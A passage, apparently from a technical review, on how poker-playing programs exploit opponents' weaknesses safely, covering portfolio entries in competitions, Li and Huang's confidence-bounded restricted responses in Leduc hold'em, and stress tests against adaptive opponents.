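| Original entry replaced by four responses | 317 ± 5 | 277 ± 4 |
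| Original entry replaced by 13 responses | 290 ± 11 | 275 ± 5 |

Both portfolios would have won, though the larger portfolio's lead was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that responses to one year's programs can earn money from the next year's. It does not measure how far the responses fell short of their predicted payoffs, because the opponents were different.

The real entries that followed did less well, with portfolio programs placing fourth, third and third in the limit events of 2012 to 2014, according to Bard. The 2012 opponents left little to exploit, and the winner earned only 29 mb/h. In 2014 there was more to win, but the portfolio won 272 mb/h from one deliberately weak program, while another competitor won 984 mb/h from it. Live estimates can find the best response only among those already in the portfolio.

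The 2013 no-limit entry is an example of an overestimate being corrected. Its portfolio held an approximate equilibrium and a data biased response to earlier competitors. In separate tests, the data biased response had lost more than 500 thousandths of a big blind per hand to several equilibrium strategies. In the competition, the program's average losses to strong opponents stayed below 200 thousandths, probably because it shifted weight to the equilibrium strategy. Another entry from the same group played only equilibrium strategies and beat most of those opponents by small amounts. The program therefore limited its losses, but it still lost chips while learning which strategy to use.

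### Confirming a weakness before exploiting it

Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), starts from equilibrium play and deviates from it only when the data confirm that the opponent is also deviating.

The program checks the opponent's frequencies repeatedly during a match, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unsafe. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the truth at each check, so a program that keeps checking will eventually get an interval that misses. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop sequences of intervals for which the chance that any interval ever misses the truth stays below a chosen limit.

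In Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang track 30 action frequencies across their 12 groups of situations, and divide the 5% between them. After *n* observations, the interval extends on each side of the observed frequency by

1.7 √(*v* (ln ln 2*v* + 0.72 ln(5.2/α))) / *n*,

where *v* = *n*/4 and α = 0.05/30. The program treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency.

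| Observations | Half-width of the interval | Observed deviation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 155 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time in a group of situations, and the opponent has folded 70 times out of 100. The interval runs from 47% to 93%. The program uses the end nearest to equilibrium, 47%, so it models the opponent as folding 17 percentage points more often than an equilibrium player, rather than the observed 40. Frequencies without a confirmed deviation keep their equilibrium values, except for adjustments that make the probabilities add up to 1.

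This directly addresses one source of selection bias. A program that picks the largest of 30 deviations will tend to pick one exaggerated by chance. Here all 30 intervals hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so even the largest confirmed deviation probably understates the real one.

The program then computes a restricted Nash response to this model at six checkpoints in an 800-hand match, raising *p*, the level of trust in the model, by at most two steps each time. Before playing any new strategy, it calculates the strategy's exploitability in the full game and rejects anything above 0.15 chips per hand. The check takes about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the strategy.

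### Results in Leduc hold'em

Li and Huang tested the method against 24 fixed opponents. Twelve had concentrated weaknesses, playing an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders. The other 12 had diffuse weaknesses, with small deviations at every decision. The table gives the gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the match and the exploitability of the worst strategy each method played, both in chips per hand.

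| Method | Gain | Worst exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | not checked |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

In a tenth of hands, the binary gate tries to exploit a suspected weakness. It switches to a full best response only after its winnings prove that exploiting the weakness is profitable, which is hard to prove from a few hundred hands because the results are so noisy. Against three opponents, the gate never switched and kept losing money on the trials.

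The simple mixture plays a best response to the cautious model half the time and an equilibrium strategy the other half. It gained slightly more than CS-RNR but was about 14 times as exploitable. Even when the model is close to equilibrium, a small predicted advantage is enough to make the best response take the same action every time.

The fixed restricted response did almost as well as CS-RNR and stayed under the limit. Most of the improvement over the gate therefore comes from the cautious model and the restricted response, and only a little from adjusting *p* during play. However, the fixed version had no check, and its exploitability reached 0.248 when *p* was 0.7.

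CS-RNR collected only 18% of the gain available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy. It confirmed weaknesses in two of the 12 diffuse opponents. An 800-hand match gives 40 to 155 observations per group of situations, but confirming a change in frequency from 0.10 to 0.28 takes about 1,000. With a different formula for the intervals and a smaller margin, the program confirmed weaknesses in one diffuse opponent after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

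### A limit on losses is not a forecast

The loss limit is immune to selection bias because it does not depend on a noisy estimate of the opponent. Searching through many candidates therefore cannot make a strategy look safer than it is. But the limit does not predict what the strategy will earn from the opponent at the table. A strategy with an exploitability of 0.15 could have a predicted gain of 0.30 and a true gain of −0.05 without breaking any guarantee.

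Li and Huang's longest matches include a mild example. Over 5,000 hands, CS-RNR left equilibrium play against two opponents and lost about 0.002 chips per hand to each, well within the limit. Li and Huang do not report the predicted payoffs, so their results cannot show how accurate those predictions were.

Even a model that understates every confirmed frequency can overrate a strategy. Suppose one group combines two betting sequences that occur equally often. An equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time after either, but the opponent folds 90% of the time after the first and 30% after the second, for a combined frequency of 60%. After 1,000 observations, the program cautiously estimates about 53% and applies this estimate to both sequences. A bluff that risks one chip to win one then has a predicted payoff of +0.05 after the second sequence, but its true payoff is −0.40. Li and Huang's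 guarantee about the model's direction assumes that the opponent deviates in the same way throughout the group.

More often the model understates how much can be won. Li and Huang built opponents for a larger version of Leduc and gave them blunders in situations that rarely come up. Against the three opponents that met the study's entry criteria, a best response would have won between 1.30 and 1.39 chips per hand. CS-RNR won nothing in 800 hands, because those situations came up too rarely to confirm the blunder. A player who used its cautious model as a forecast would have concluded that there was nothing to win.

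In limit hold'em, the portfolio's loss limit of about 100 mb/h holds only in the abstract game. Leduc hold'em is small enough for CS-RNR to check the full game.

### Opponents who change or set traps

Confidence sequences and Exp4 both rely on past results, which can be misleading once an opponent changes strategy. Exp4's weights depend on total winnings. If one response looks 100 mb/h better than another for 1,500 hands and then becomes 100 mb/h worse, the totals will not be level again until hand 3,000, the end of the match.

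Even against a hostile opponent, Exp4 guarantees expected winnings over a long match that are nearly as high as those of the best single response in hindsight. But this comparison assumes the opponent would have played the same way against that single response. An opponent who adapts would have played differently, and Bard points out that this can make the guarantee uninformative.

Li and Huang ran three stress tests of CS-RNR in Leduc, each with five 800-hand matches. They compared it with a version that had no loss limit and would play a full best response to its model.

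- One opponent computed a new best response whenever the program changed its strategy. The worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips, while the version without a limit lost an average of 1.79 per hand.
- Another opponent set a trap. It began with a large diffuse weakness, waited until the program started to exploit it, and then switched to a best response. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match, and the version without a limit lost 1.25.
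- The last played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before developing a weakness. CS-RNR was slow to notice and stayed at equilibrium play. The method never discards old observations, so a deviation of 0.40 that starts halfway through the match appears as only about 0.20 by the end.

No hand in these tests exceeded the loss limit. This follows from how the program computes the limit, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works. The comparison with the unlimited version is more informative because it shows how much the program can lose by relying on an accurate model of past play when the opponent has set a trap.

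A limit of 0.15 chips per hand could still let a perfectly prepared opponent win 120 chips over 800 hands. Hu and colleagues instead give their poker program a fixed budget for the whole session. Every departure from the baseline strategy uses up some of this budget in proportion to how much it changes the action probabilities, and nothing refills it. The program also compares the opponent's recent actions with the longer record, and returns to the baseline if they differ too much.

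With a fixed budget, the program has to decide whether to take a small opportunity now or save the budget for a better one later. Its estimates of both values can be wrong. Hu and colleagues prove that if its estimates of immediate gain are within *g* of the truth and its estimates of the remaining budget's value are within *h*, its choice is at most 2*g* + 4*h* worse than the best available candidate. In Leduc, a program that considered future opportunities captured 78% of the valuable ones that came late in a session, compared with 63% for one that considered only the current decision.
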